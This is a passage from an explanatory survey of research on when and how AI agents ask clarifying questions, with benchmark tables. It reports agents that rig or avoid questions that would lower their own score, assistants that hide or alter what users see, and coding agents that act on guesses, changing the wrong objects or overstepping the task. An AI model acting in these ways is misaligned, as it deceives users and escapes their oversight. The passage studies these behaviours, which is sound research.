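In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the advice of whichever parent the child asks. Being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor is worth 1. The type of learning depends on what the parents would say:

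| Parents' advice | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on what | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

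In the second row, the child can't make "banker" more likely, but when the parents disagree, the choice of which parent to ask still decides the career. In the third row, the child would ask the mother even if asking her carried a penalty of 1 under both goals, since 9 is still better than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on this choice in a small grid, with the mother's advice as the correct goal. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them and went straight to the banker's money. Without an answer, it counted each career as half its goal, which gave it a score of 4.9 by its own measure. Its true score was −0.1, while an agent that used the mother's advice scored 0.9. An agent of this kind may therefore avoid asking a question because it can predict that the answer would lower its score by its own measure.

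Their remedy is to define the goal as what the user would have said under a fixed procedure that the agent can't change. For example, the goal could be whatever the user would have written down if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still ask questions, but only to find out what the user would have said. Such a goal is hard to define exactly, and it may prevent the user from changing their mind. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while the agent is running is almost certain to be riggable.

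### Hiding things from the user

An agent that has exactly the same goals as the user may still have a reason to interfere with what the user sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) identifies three such reasons in assistance games where neither the agent nor the user sees everything.

The agent may know something it can't tell the user, but it can still use that knowledge to limit the choices it offers. For example, if it knows which versions of a program will work on the user's computer, it can leave the others off the list.

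The agent may also want to learn a preference. In their example, a user cares a lot about whether a computer has a graphics processor, and a little about the brand of its main processor. Only machines without graphics processors are available, so the user's choice would reveal only their brand preference. The agent in effect queries the user by making one of the machines look as if it has a graphics processor, and uses the user's choice to guide later jobs.

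The third reason is that less information can lead to fewer mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, and a short summary identifies only the better setting. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a user who reads the summary earns 3.93 on average and one who reads the manual earns 3.86. The manual's reader earns less because they make more mistakes when they know that the difference is only 1 point. This result depends on the Boltzmann model, and the researchers didn't test it on people.

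Emmons and colleagues prove that the first two reasons disappear if the user and the agent can send each other messages freely, because at least one best solution then involves no interference. Real messages take effort and people can misunderstand them, so some incentive to interfere may remain. The proof also doesn't cover users who make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues suggest that an assistant could disclose when it hides something and let the user override it.

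## Language models that compose and select questions

An agent can't choose a goal that is missing from its list. In most work so far, a designer wrote that list and the questions by hand. A language model can write both from the user's request, so the agent can take on tasks that nobody prepared it for. But assigning probabilities to the goals becomes harder, because the model's estimates for goals it has just generated are often wrong.

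The simplest approach doesn't use probabilities. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) prompts a language model to interview the user with free-form questions. It concludes that this can work better than other ways of learning preferences, such as having users label examples or write a prompt. The interviews were sometimes more accurate and took users less effort. But the model keeps no explicit record of which goals are still possible, and the paper suggests adding a measure of uncertainty. Later methods add such a measure in roughly the same way.

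### From a request to a question

Suppose a user tells a computer agent to tidy up the downloads folder. The agent can choose a question in six steps:

1. The language model samples possible goals from the request, and the agent drops any that contradict the user's earlier answers.
2. The agent gives the remaining goals equal weight.
3. The model proposes several questions, each with a fixed set of answers.
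4. For every question and every goal, the model predicts how a user with that goal would answer.
5. The agent scores the questions by information gain and asks the best one.
6. The agent reweights the goals after the reply, or rules some out and samples new ones.

The language model therefore also supplies the response model. If p₁ to p_N are the predicted answers under N sampled goals, and H is the entropy, the score is

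$$IG(q) \approx H\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n p_n\Big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_n H(p_n)$$

Suppose the model samples three goals and proposes two questions. The table shows the predicted chance of a "yes":

| Question | Free up disk space | Sort files by type | Find tax documents | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "May I delete files?" | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.95 − 0.47 = 0.48 bits |
| "Do you open this folder every day?" | 60% | 50% | 40% | 1.00 − 0.98 = 0.02 bits |

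The agent asks about deleting files. A "yes" raises the probability of the first goal to 82% and lowers the others to 9% each. A "no" lowers the first to 5% and raises the others to 47% each.

As with volume removal, an agent that used only the first term of the formula would pick the second question and learn almost nothing. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) point out in *BED-LLM* that several earlier methods use only this term because they assume that the goal fully determines the answer.

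Choudhury and colleagues use a simpler update than Bayes' rule. They drop a goal if the model gives the user's actual answer a probability below some threshold, and weight the rest equally. With a threshold of 20%, a "yes" in the example would leave only the first goal. One bad prediction can permanently exclude the true goal, because the agent also checks every new sample against all the earlier answers.

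The agent has to do a lot of computation before it asks a question. In one test, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, use 20 sampled goals and five questions, so the agent must predict 100 answers per turn. They consider this worthwhile because the user's time is more valuable than computation.

### Which probabilities to trust

An agent could ask the language model directly how likely each goal is. Choudhury and colleagues found that models put far too much probability on a few options. Even GPT-4o often suggested possibilities that earlier answers had ruled out, and it did so more as the conversation got longer.

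The estimates can also contradict each other. An agent can predict the answer from a goal or infer the goal from an answer. Under Bayes' rule, both methods give the same probability for each combination of goal and answer, but with a language model they generally don't. Choudhury and colleagues recommend predicting answers from goals when the goals are more complex than the answers. A multiple-choice question has only a few answers, so the agent can get the probability of each directly, whereas a goal could be any piece of text.

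Kobalczyk and colleagues compared equal weights with the model's own probabilities in a game of 20 Questions about 15 animals, limited to ten questions. The score, from 0 to 10, reflects how highly the model ranked the right animal in its final guesses. With Llama 3 70B, equal weights scored 6.3, the model's probabilities scored 3.9, and letting the model write one question at a time without any calculation scored 5.9. The three methods ranked in the same order with GPT-3.5, but with GPT-4o-mini even the model's probabilities did better than no calculation.

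Choudhury and colleagues ran a larger test with all 20 questions and 100 targets in each category. These are the success rates for GPT-4o:

| How the agent chooses its question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model writes one | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The model reasons first, then writes one | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| The model picks from a list, given sampled targets | 70% | 50% | 42% |
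| The most even split of the sampled targets | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Information gain, without filtering the samples | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Information gain, with filtering (BED-LLM) | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Removing the filter hurt performance the most. Without it, information gain did worse than no calculation on animals and things, because the agent was choosing questions to separate targets that it should already have ruled out. In the third row, the model had the same kind of candidate questions and filtered samples as BED-LLM, but it was worse than the formula at picking the best question.

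A second language model played the user in these games, and most of the questions had clear answers. Choudhury and colleagues also tried the method on film preferences, asking 200 simulated users five questions each. BED-LLM's recommendations still scored higher, but questions that the model wrote unaided came closer to matching it than in the game. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer was no better than using the unaided questions, as the downloads example would suggest.

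When sampled goals get equal weights, the total weight on each kind of goal depends on how finely the model divides it. If the model samples "sort by type", "sort by date", "sort by project" and "free up disk space", sorting gets 75% of the weight only because the model split it into three goals. Removing duplicates doesn't help, since these are different goals. The agent may then ask how to sort the files when the user mainly cares that it doesn't delete anything.

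*AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single score instead of a list of weighted goals. A language model rates, from 0 to 1, how far a request is from what the user really needs to know, and the agent uses the rating to decide how many facts to look up before it replies. This improved its coverage of unstated needs by 7 percentage points on 100 requests. But the rating was poorly calibrated, with a correlation of −0.33 where a good estimate would give a positive one. It was a useful signal to look further, but it didn't reliably measure how much that would help.

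### Questions as test cases

The predictions in step 4 are more reliable if the agent can compute them. Kobalczyk and colleagues did this for programming. The model writes several candidate programs for a vague request, and each question asks the user for the correct output for a sample input. The agent predicts the answers by running the programs. Suppose the request is to remove all elements that occur more than once. For the list 4, 4, 3, 5, 5, some programs return 4, 3, 5 and others return only 3, so the user's answer would show which behavior they meant.

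The table shows the share of generated programs that passed a benchmark's hidden tests, before any questions and after four:

| Benchmark | Model | No questions | Four questions, unselected | Four questions, chosen by information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval (simpler) | GPT-3.5 | 47% | 76% | 85% |
| HumanEval (simpler) | GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 84% | 84% |
| APPS (harder) | GPT-3.5 | 32% | 70% | 77% |
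| APPS (harder) | GPT-4o-mini | 35% | 75% | 87% |

Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that selection matters less for more capable models. That is true on HumanEval, but on APPS the more capable model gained more from selection (12 points against 8). The results probably differ because HumanEval's simpler problems left GPT-4o-mini, the more capable model, little room to improve. All the models in these studies are much weaker than those of late 2026, so it is uncertain how much a current model would gain.

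The answers came from the correct program, so they were all right. Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to the user's intentions, because input-output examples help a model write correct code even when the request is clear.

### Letting the model propose features

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model only to propose and rank features and to word the questions. GPT-4 proposes ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. A conventional Bayesian model then maintains a probability distribution over how much the user cares about each feature. It compares the 990 possible pairs of options, where each option has two features, and picks the pair with the highest information gain. GPT-4 turns this pair into a readable question with two sample articles.

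Unlike most studies in this section, this one had real users, about 40 for each version. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose between real articles 15 times. Given the same answers, the Bayesian model predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did. It also selected more useful pairs than GPT-4 did. But in one comparison, GPT-4's open-ended questions did far better than either model's pairs. An open-ended question lets the user mention something outside the ten features, such as a dislike of long articles, which the Bayesian model cannot record.

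### Goals written as sentences

*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu et al., 2024) lets the user reply freely and keeps the candidate goals as sentences. For each goal, a language model plays a user who has it, and the agent calculates how likely this simulated user would be to give the real user's reply. For example, "I'd like something sweet" is more likely from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. The model also plays a user with no stated goal. If the reply is most likely from this user, as it might be for "I'd like something refreshing", the agent asks the model for new goals to add to the list.

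The calculation requires the probability of each word in the user's reply, which the researchers could get only from open models. In a test with 20 rephrased answers to multiple-choice questions, a small Llama model found a rephrasing of the right answer 94% of the time. However, the user's reply was the original wording of that answer, so the test mainly measured whether the model could recognize a paraphrase.

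In simulated shopping and household tasks, human raters did not rate the method significantly higher than a version that kept no list of goals and planned from the conversation. They did rate it higher than a version that kept a list but asked the language model which goal was most likely. A list of goals may therefore not help unless the agent can rank them well.

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, let the user's goals change during the conversation and replace the role-play with a tournament, in which a language model judges which of two sets of goals fits the conversation better. The agent keeps the sets that win most often, but a set's win rate isn't the probability that it is correct. A set that wins 75% of its comparisons may still be wrong, and if the true goals aren't in the tournament, a wrong set will win.

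In one test of 30 multiple-choice questions, the tournament picked the right answer every time when the list was certain to include it. When a model had to write the list, accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as when a model answered the questions directly (37%). In the main tests, at least one version of the method did at least as well as planning from the conversation in every domain, at a slightly higher cost per turn. Language models simulated the users and gave the scores.

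### Training a model to ask

These methods add calculations to a model that would otherwise tend to answer immediately. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this tendency comes from training. Raters usually compare single replies, and a complete answer looks more helpful than a question, even if the answer is based on a guess about what the user meant.

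One method scores a clarifying question by the final answers it leads to. Suppose people ask about "football", and some mean soccer while others mean the American game. The method simulates one user for each meaning. Each simulated user answers the clarifying question, and the model then gives its final answer. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. A direct answer is scored the same way and wins ties, which discourages unnecessary questions. The model then trains on pairs of replies in which one scored higher than the other. This is a one-question version of what Laidlaw and colleagues propose for language models.

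The researchers tested this on 1,960 factual questions, of which 60% were ambiguous. The scores combine how many of the expected answers the model found with how many of its answers were right, and have a maximum of 100:

| Model | Always answers directly | Asks, after training on examples | Asks, after adding ratings of single replies | Asks, after adding simulated next turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
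| Llama 2 | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Asking clarifying questions also raised Llama 3's score on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9. This is suspicious, because there was nothing to clarify. The simulated users knew the expected answer, and although the researchers removed replies that stated it outright, other hints could remain. A real user who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer and couldn't give such hints.

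The models in the table either always ask or never ask, but another version learned when to ask. With Llama 2, it answered 44% of questions without asking one of its own and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random. Learning when to ask therefore improved the score much less than learning what to ask.

### Asking when several actions remain possible

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method that lets a robot decide when to ask for help even if the model's probabilities can't be trusted. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one.

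In their example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible actions, and the robot adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the robot reads off the probability of each letter. (The probabilities of whole sentences would depend too much on their length.)

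To set a threshold, the researchers collect 400 situations in which they know the right action, and record the probability the model gives that action. If the target success rate is 85%, they choose the highest threshold that the right action meets in at least 341 of the 400. Suppose this is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30 and everything else less than 0.2, the robot keeps both bowls as options and asks the user to choose. If only one option met the threshold, the robot would act without asking.

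In symbols, f(y) is the model's probability for option y, and ε is the acceptable failure rate. The threshold is 1 − q̂, where q̂ is the 341st smallest value of 1 − f(right action) in the 400 situations. The robot keeps the set

$$C = \{\,y : f(y) \ge 1 - \hat q\,\}, \qquad P(\text{right action} \in C) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

The guarantee assumes that the new situation comes from the same source as the other 400. Its right action is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401, so the chance that it meets the threshold is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's probabilities being accurate, but the robot has to ask more often if they are poor. In tests with similar success rates, the robot asked 67% of the time with PaLM 2 and 86% of the time with GPT-3.5.

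The 85% is an average over all the sets of 400 situations that the researchers might have collected. To be 99% sure of reaching 85% with their particular set, they have to aim for about 89%. If a task has several steps, they record the lowest probability that the model gives to any of the right actions in the sequence, so that a single threshold covers the whole task.

On a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo led to the right action 87% of the time, compared with 62% for a robot that never asked for help. A simpler rule, which adds options until their probabilities reach a set total, matched KnowNo's success rate but needed help 81% of the time. In a second experiment, the robot sorted food over several steps and asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. KnowNo's guarantee can therefore require a lot of the user's attention.

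It also leaves out several ways to fail:

- The robot may misperceive the scene or drop the bowl. In the kitchen it completed only 76% of tasks, although it had the right action in 87%.
- The user may choose the wrong option.
- New situations may differ from the ones that set the threshold. Data from an office kitchen guarantees nothing in someone's home.
- Failures may be concentrated in one kind of situation. A robot could meet an 85% target while getting every metal bowl wrong, if metal bowls are rare enough.

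The last problem is the most serious for safety, because the method counts a fire in the microwave and a misplaced apple as one failure each. A designer can lower ε, but the robot will then ask more questions about low-stakes tasks too. KnowNo also offers the user the options that are left without looking for the most informative question. Ren and colleagues suggest combining it with methods that do look for one.

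### From an answer to a plan

After getting an answer, the agent can translate it into a formal goal for a planner or pass the text back to a language model. Suppose the customer in the rent example replies, "Leave enough in checking for groceries." The agent could add the fluent *money in checking* to the goal. A complete classical planner then either finds a plan for this goal in its model of the world or establishes that none exists. But the planner can't check whether the goal matches what the customer meant. Here it doesn't, because *money in checking* would be true even if the account held only a dollar.

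If the agent passes on the text instead, no meaning is lost through translation, and the model can estimate what the customer spends on groceries. But the plan is then not guaranteed to leave that much in the account. Ma and colleagues take this approach, with GPT-4o-mini as the planner in their 2024 experiments. They acknowledge that formal languages help to guarantee safe behavior, but find them unintuitive for most users and less expressive than ordinary language. In the 2025 paper, they do not claim that the resulting behavior is optimal.

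The test cases in Kobalczyk and colleagues' work are a compromise because they guarantee that the programs the agent keeps give the right outputs only for the inputs it asked the user about. On APPS, 13% of GPT-4o-mini's programs still failed the hidden tests after four well-chosen questions.

An agent could also let a language model write the plan, then check the plan against the conditions it was able to formalize. In the rent example, the agent could reject any plan that leaves less than $200 in checking. It would first have to ask the customer one more question, to confirm that $200 is enough for groceries.

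## Whether language-model agents ask when they need to

The methods in the previous section give the agent a built-in procedure for asking questions. Most language-model agents have no such procedure, so the model itself has to recognize that information is missing, decide whether to ask, and choose the question. Researchers test this by removing facts from a task and recording what the agent does.

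### Hidden conditions in planning problems

Sikes and Sreedharan tested language models on the goal alignment problem, in which the stated goal is incomplete and the user's plan works only in the user's model of the agent. They generated 500 problems, 100 in each of five standard planning domains. The true goal had four or five conditions on average, and the stated goal included about two of them. They gave the user mistaken beliefs by adding two to four facts to the user's version of the starting state. Each model received the stated goal, the user's plan and both versions of the starting state, and had to list every condition in the true goal.

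Most of the results come from two open models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B. Mistral-Small-24B finished enough problems only in Blocksworld, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model failed to finish most problems. In the first experiment, the researchers asked each model directly for the true goal, using two differently worded prompts. No model asked a question. But the prompts required a final answer in a set format, with no mention that anyone could reply, so a person might well have guessed too.

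In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to write questions. Another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, answered them as the simulated user, and the researchers then repeated the two original prompts with its answers added. The table shows the share of problems in which the model listed exactly the right conditions, before and after it received answers:

| Model | Domain | First prompt | Second prompt |
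| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | Blocksworld | 13% → 42% | 11% → 47% |
| | Childsnack | 20% → 18% | 17% → 22% |
| | Driverlog | 31% → 32% | 16% → 30% |
| | Rovers | 22% → 21% | 13% → 25% |
| | Satellite | 4% → 8% | 1% → 10% |
| Qwen | Blocksworld | 19% → 27% | 18% → 28% |
| | Childsnack | 24% → 13% | 20% → 11% |
| | Driverlog | 39% → 31% | 33% → 36% |
| | Rovers | 52% → 37% | 43% → 32% |
| | Satellite | 12% → 11% | 1% → 11% |
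| Mistral | Blocksworld | 3% → 7% | 3% → 15% |

Gemma gained most in Blocksworld, where the share of hidden conditions it found rose from 33% to 66% with the first prompt. Qwen did worse with that prompt in four of the five domains. In Rovers, its main problem was adding conditions the user didn't want. The share of its answers with such conditions rose from 5% to 34%, while the share of hidden conditions it found fell only from 75% to 70%. One such false condition makes the whole answer wrong. Across all five domains, the share of answers with false conditions rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to more than a third for Qwen.

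The simulated user may have caused some of these errors. It saw the true goal and the questions but not the user's plan, and more than 80% of Qwen's questions were about how the plan related to the goal. When Qwen asked why the plan included an action, the simulated user could only guess. It sometimes said that the list of goals in the problem file was complete, although the file Qwen had seen left out about half of them. At other times it repeated the question or answered only yes or no. It also often listed the conditions of the true goal, so the model only had to copy them. Sikes and Sreedharan didn't count how often each of these happened, so it is hard to say how much the results depend on the models' questions and how much on the quality of the answers.

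The percentages also leave out problems that a model didn't finish, as many as 41 of 100 in Rovers. The models tested are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the study doesn't measure how those would behave.

### Inferring what the user wants

If an agent can work out the missing part, it may not need to ask. Two benchmarks from 2026 test this ability without letting the agent ask questions.

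*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents on a simulated iPhone. In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's wireless earbuds to listen to a podcast, one earbud each. The agent has to connect the earbuds, combine the stereo channels and center the balance, or one person will miss part of the sound. The benchmark has 205 such scenarios, covering privacy, accessibility, irreversible actions and other unstated needs. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios, compared with 39.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 38.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. The scores are low partly because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. Agents often failed because they acted without first checking settings they could have looked up.

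Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, studied real chatbot conversations, treating what users requested or corrected in later messages as evidence of what they had wanted from the first reply. They found an average of 2.9 such expectations per conversation. When six models were shown only the first message, the best predicted about 40% of the expectations, even with ten guesses. GPT-4o's replies averaged 2.72 out of 5 for meeting them, the highest score of the six. The other five models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The way the expectations were collected also makes the test hard, because users have no reason to follow up on an expectation that the first reply already met.

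The two benchmarks call for different remedies. An agent can check whether a file has a backup, so asking would waste the user's time. But it has to ask which of two equally reasonable report formats the user prefers, because it can't find that out by checking.

### How often agents ask

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user. The table shows how often each model used the tool at least once in a run. The figures in parentheses are the gain, in percentage points, in the share of tasks that the model solved in at least one of three attempts:

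| Model | Using online tools | Office work | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% (+32) | 87% (+7) | 81% (+22) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% (+31) | 48% (+7) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% (+32) | 79% (+6) | 11% (0) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% (+26) | 18% (+5) | 12% (+4) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% (+21) | 32% (+4) | 0% (−1) |

The same model can ask often in one kind of work and rarely in another. Asking rarely is sometimes reasonable, because the agents could reliably infer the missing information in 35 of the 100 coding tasks. Sonnet solved 79% of the coding tasks without the tool for asking questions. But asking raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%, so some questions the other models didn't ask would probably have helped.

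How often a model asks also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and controls what information it receives. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in each of four harnesses. It used seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. Agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete tasks with three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% with the fourth, NullClaw. Average rates varied more between harnesses than between models.

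Nobody replied to these questions. Huang and colleagues instead estimated the effect of a reply by replacing each run that contained a question with the same agent's results on the complete task:

| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if someone had replied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 77% | 99% | 77% | – |
| Goal | 14% | 93% | 13% | 37% |
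| Context | 21% | 92% | 19% | 29% |
| Constraints | 78% | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The last row is the most worrying for safety. An agent that doesn't know what it must avoid can finish the job without noticing a gap, whereas one that doesn't know what to produce gets stuck and so has a reason to ask. With complete information, agents succeeded about three times in four, so the estimate of 3% implies that agents asked in about 4% of the runs with missing constraints. In the rest, they could respect the missing constraints only by luck. The estimates are optimistic, because they assume that one question gets the user to supply everything that is missing.

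In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents act on unclear requests. The tasks were software maintenance, such as deleting old branches of a project or rolling back a release. The requests varied in how clearly they named the action and its target. For example, "the old one" might fit several objects. The researchers tested five combinations of model and harness, using Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. In 56% to 68% of the runs in which the agent acted, it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. Most of the 2,208 requests were deliberately unclear, so errors would be less common in ordinary work. The researchers also turned off the harnesses' own requests for approval, so the only safeguard was a question from the agent.

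### Whether the questions find the gap

An agent can ask often and still miss the fact it needs. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 tasks, half in coding and half in querying databases. Each task had three to five gaps that the agent couldn't fill by searching or guessing. For example, one task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without defining "quick". A simulated user supplied the missing fact if the agent asked about one of the gaps, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

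| Task | Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps found | Relevant questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Databases | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Coding | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
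| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The GPT models asked too little, and Gemini's questions about databases were often too broad. The drop in solved tasks looks severe partly because an agent had to fill every gap to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of filling each of four gaps would fill them all only 13% of the time.

Most of the gaps became visible only after work had begun. When Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not look at the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss many gaps. The skill of finding gaps seems to be trainable. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for finding gaps with relevant questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on.

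*CLEAT* (2026) reports a related problem with judging agents by how often they ask. An agent trained with its method asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, it chose correctly between asking and answering 84% of the time. Other methods that asked at similar rates could be much worse at telling vague instructions from clear ones. *CONTRA* (2026), which studies code generation, reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions.

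Agents also seem to pay more attention to some kinds of information than to others. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) lists the facts that an agent should establish before it changes any code. Three coding agents covered the purpose and scope of a request best. Codex covered only 42% of the facts about how the code was organized and the same share of facts about what the data meant. Claude Code's lowest score was 54%, for code organization. An agent could find many of these facts in the code itself, so it can often fill the gaps by reading more before asking anything.

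### Results with the newest models

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tests some of the strongest models available that month on 100 software projects from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each project had paid at least $4,000. The agent reads an incomplete request, questions a simulated client for as long as it chooses, and then builds the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client, and a supervising program checks each reply for accuracy and completeness before the agent receives it. This avoids many of the bad answers seen in Sikes and Sreedharan's study.

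GPT-6 Astra delivered software that passed every test in 67% of projects, Claude Opus 5 in 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 60%. With 100 projects, these differences could be chance. The researchers measured the effect of asking on two weaker models:

| Model | No questions | After questioning the client | All requirements given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

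Asking questions therefore recovered between half and two thirds of the performance lost to the incomplete request. Part of this gain probably has little to do with the client's wishes, because the tests require the software to use particular input and output formats. An agent that never asked might build something useful that still failed the tests.

The agents also answered written questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%, the highest of the nine models. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, agents described it wrongly 3% to 6% of the time.

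SWE-Clar's instructions told the agents to ask about critical details, so it shows that strong models can ask useful questions when told to, but it doesn't test whether they would do so unprompted. Agents also had to ask all their questions at the start. The researchers defend this with evidence from the original projects, where 69% of the requirements that clients revealed after their first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The other 31% came later, when an agent in this benchmark could no longer ask.

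### Evidence from everyday use

Anthropic has published data on how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. According to a summary posted by CFA UK, on the most complex work the agent pauses to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls* reports that Claude asks about twice as many questions on highly complex tasks as on simple ones. Both figures suggest that the agent asks more when more can go wrong.

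But most of these stops have little to do with unclear goals. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* lists the most common reasons: the agent offered a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, sought diagnostic information in 21%, and was clarifying a vague request in only 13%. The same summary reports that people most often interrupted the agent to supply technical context it lacked (32%). In some of these cases, the agent perhaps should have asked.

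Usage data can't show how often an agent fails to ask, because a wrong assumption isn't recorded unless the user notices it. Researchers can measure this with benchmarks because they know what information they removed from the tasks. That may be why the usage data look more reassuring than the benchmark results, although the tasks also differ.

### Too many questions and too few

Pu and colleagues write that questions interrupt the user, delay the work, and, when there are too many, reduce the user's trust in the agent. The benefit of further questions also tends to shrink. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied questions put to a simulated user before coding began. As the number of questions rose, performance often leveled off or fell, while the burden on the user kept growing.

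An agent can adjust to these costs if it knows about them. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one test that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, and in another that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure:

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Average share of each task's steps completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
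| No user to ask | 0 | 39% |
| Very busy | 124 | 56% |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 65% |

The extra 142 questions added less than half as much per question as the first 124. Whether they were worth asking depends on the user's time and on how much the unfinished steps matter, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

The case for asking more is that people are poor at catching wrong assumptions afterward. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those actions may have been harmless, but Anthropic connects the figure with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. According to the CFA UK summary, experienced users let the agent run without approving each action in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users also interrupt more often, so they haven't stopped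 paying attention, but with fewer routine checks they depend more on the agent to stop at the right moment.

The developers' published guidelines leave much of the decision about when to ask to the model's judgment. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has been organized since October 2026 around values that include faithfulness to what people intend. It treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. A model could follow that principle either by asking about an unclear instruction or by inferring what it means. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more specific about long tasks. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid losing time while waiting for a reply, for example by working on something else or making choices that are easy to reverse. It also wants Claude to be especially cautious before destructive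 actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

This is close to what an agent would do if it weighed each question's EVOI against the downside of asking. Ji and colleagues tested agents from several developers and found little of this caution. The agents were only slightly less likely to act when a request pointed to shared or live systems, where a mistake would spread and be hard to undo.
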